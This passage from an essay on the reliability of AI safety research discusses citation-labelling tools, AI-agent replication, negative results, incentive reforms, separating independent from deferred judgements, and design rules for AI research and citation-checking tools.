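Rife and colleagues are right that the test does not show how well Scite applies its own definitions. But people who use Scite to check a paper would want to know if later authors called the paper discredited, and this label puts that warning in the same category as neutral mentions. The dispute over definitions also doesn't affect the finding that 70% of the citations had no label.

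Across Scite's database, 6.5% of citations are supporting and 0.8% are contrasting. A paper with eight supporting citations for every contrasting one is therefore about average, although the ratio looks like strong approval. In *Scite*, a review of the service for librarians, Stacy Brody adds that it counts citing statements instead of citing articles, so one article that mentions a paper five times can add five to the total. The service is useful for finding criticism, but the absence of contrasting labels is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

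### Replication and negative results

Better records cannot replace missing evidence, but AI agents could make independent checks cheaper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an agent that replicated claims from a number of papers. It also failed on several papers whose results its developers believe are sound, so they do not treat its failures as evidence against the original work.

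An agent can also replicate a flawed result, because rerunning the original code on the original model repeats any mistake in the experiment's design. To test a claim about language models in general, the agent should use new models and write some of the prompts itself.

Publishing negative results would reduce the publication bias that Nissen and colleagues modelled. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four research attempts by an AI system, gives one example from AI safety. It describes a study of whether jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) can be detected using semantic entropy, a measure of how much the model's answers vary in meaning. The method worked poorly, and a conference published the result in 2025. One of the conference's AI reviewers praised its "clear empirical negative results". This single example shows that negative results can get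 published, but it doesn't show that researchers have much reason to write them up.

### Changing the incentives

Navaie's proposed code would require authors to report negative findings and, for major safety claims, to arrange at least one independent attempt to break the result. Navaie would select some claims for checking by lottery, to stop researchers from choosing only their safest ones. If a conference checked 10% of major claims, a laboratory that published ten would have a 65% chance of having at least one checked.

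A lottery would have a second benefit, which Navaie does not discuss. Unlike most replication projects, it would produce a random sample, which would show how often AI safety claims fail to replicate and whether the failures have more citations than the successes.

The code also addresses research that is too dangerous to publish. A team could release everything, remove the hazardous details, share them only with vetted outsiders, or delay their release. A committee with at least one independent reviewer would sign a public record of what the team had withheld, why, and when to reconsider. Under this system, readers of the early papers on AI and biological weapons could have known whether unpublished evidence existed and who had examined it.

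These measures are expensive, and a company that adopts them when its competitors don't may fall behind. Navaie suggests that conferences make them a condition of accepting papers and that funders reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute important claims. Small research groups would need extra help, because otherwise only large organisations could afford to comply. Navaie describes the code as a proposal whose effects nobody has yet tested.

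### Correcting the record

A replication helps only if readers learn about it, but authors who cite a study rarely cite its replication. Publishing a correction separately from the original study is therefore not enough. Preprint authors can add a prominent note to the original page, and forum authors can edit the top of a post. Navaie's code would also require a public page where anybody could report an error and see the authors' response.

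LessWrong revisits older work in an annual review, in which users nominate posts that are at least a year old, write new assessments of them and vote. This gives authors a reason to admit what they would now change, and readers can see the assessments beside the original post. But users are most likely to nominate posts they remember, and their votes measure how much they value a post, not necessarily whether it was right. It would also be useful to review some randomly chosen posts that many later authors had relied on.

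### Separating your own view from other people's

People can reduce copying by reporting both what they think from the evidence they have examined themselves and what they think after taking other people's views into account. The first judgement is more useful to someone combining opinions, and the second is usually the better guide to a decision.

Suppose Ana and Ben both start with even odds on a claim. Each finds separate evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true, so each puts its probability at 75%. Together, their evidence multiplies the odds by nine, which makes the claim 90% likely. But if Ben had no evidence and trusted Ana, the right answer would still be 75%. Someone who hears "75%" from both of them can't tell which case applies unless Ben explains where his figure came from.

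Saying whether a view is independent takes a sentence or two, and it would make surveys of AI timelines much easier to interpret. It matters most for senior researchers, because so many people defer to them. However, people cannot always tell how independent their own views are, so naming the evidence behind a view is more informative than calling it independent.

### Rules for AI research tools

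Developers could build several of these safeguards into AI research tools. For example, a tool could search separately for evidence against a claim, with as many rounds of searching as it runs for evidence in favor. Searching separately should reduce the influence of result order that Xiao and colleagues found, although their experiment did not test this. The tool shouldn't give both sides equal weight in its answer just because it searched equally for each. If a thorough search finds one poor study against a claim and ten good ones for it, the tool should report that.

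The tool should hide citation counts while a model chooses and assesses papers. In Chupilkin's experiment, agents chose a wider range of papers when they couldn't see popularity counts. Jinadu and colleagues found that merely telling a model to ignore prestige works less well. The tool should also hide authors' names and venues at this stage, but keep dates and retraction notices visible. This would only partly solve the problem, because models still favour some papers when they can't see any counts, and a search engine may already have ranked the candidates by citations.

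A tool should also report how its sources depend on one another. In the invented example, it could report that eight papers describe four experiments and list the papers on each one. Software can detect shared authors and datasets fairly easily, but shared assumptions are harder. Asking several AI models to look for them may not help much, because the models tend to make similar choices.

Finally, the tool should show the passage that supports each statement, so that readers can check the statement against it. AI models can do some of this checking. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,453 citing sentences, mostly about machine learning, together with passages from the cited papers. Researchers had deliberately distorted many of the sentences, for example by changing a number or extending a finding about Twitter to all social media.

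The models distinguished correct sentences from incorrect ones with a reported accuracy of 94% to 98%, but were much worse at identifying the type of error. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, they scored at least 0.92 when the passage had nothing to do with the claim. They scored only 0.28 to 0.53 for overgeneralisation, and 0.19 to 0.43 when the passage supported only part of the sentence. A survey about "extinction or disempowerment" came to be described as one about extinction through this subtler kind of error.

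The reported accuracy may be too high. On the same scale, the models scored 0.78 to 0.86 for recognising correct sentences. Even a perfect score for incorrect sentences would give an average of at most 0.93, but the reported average is higher than that for seven of the eight models.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where about two-thirds of the sentences were wrong. Suppose a checker catches 95% of serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of other citations. If 8% of citations are seriously wrong, as in medicine, then among 1,000 citations it would correctly flag 76 and wrongly flag 46. More than a third of its warnings would be mistaken, so a person should read the passage before removing a source.

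AI citation checkers can also raise false alarms about recent papers. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of these checkers, found that several models wrongly flagged genuine references more often when the cited paper was published after the model's training data ended. Two newer Anthropic models did not show this increase. Because so much AI safety research is recent, users should test a checker on recent references they know are genuine before relying on its warnings.
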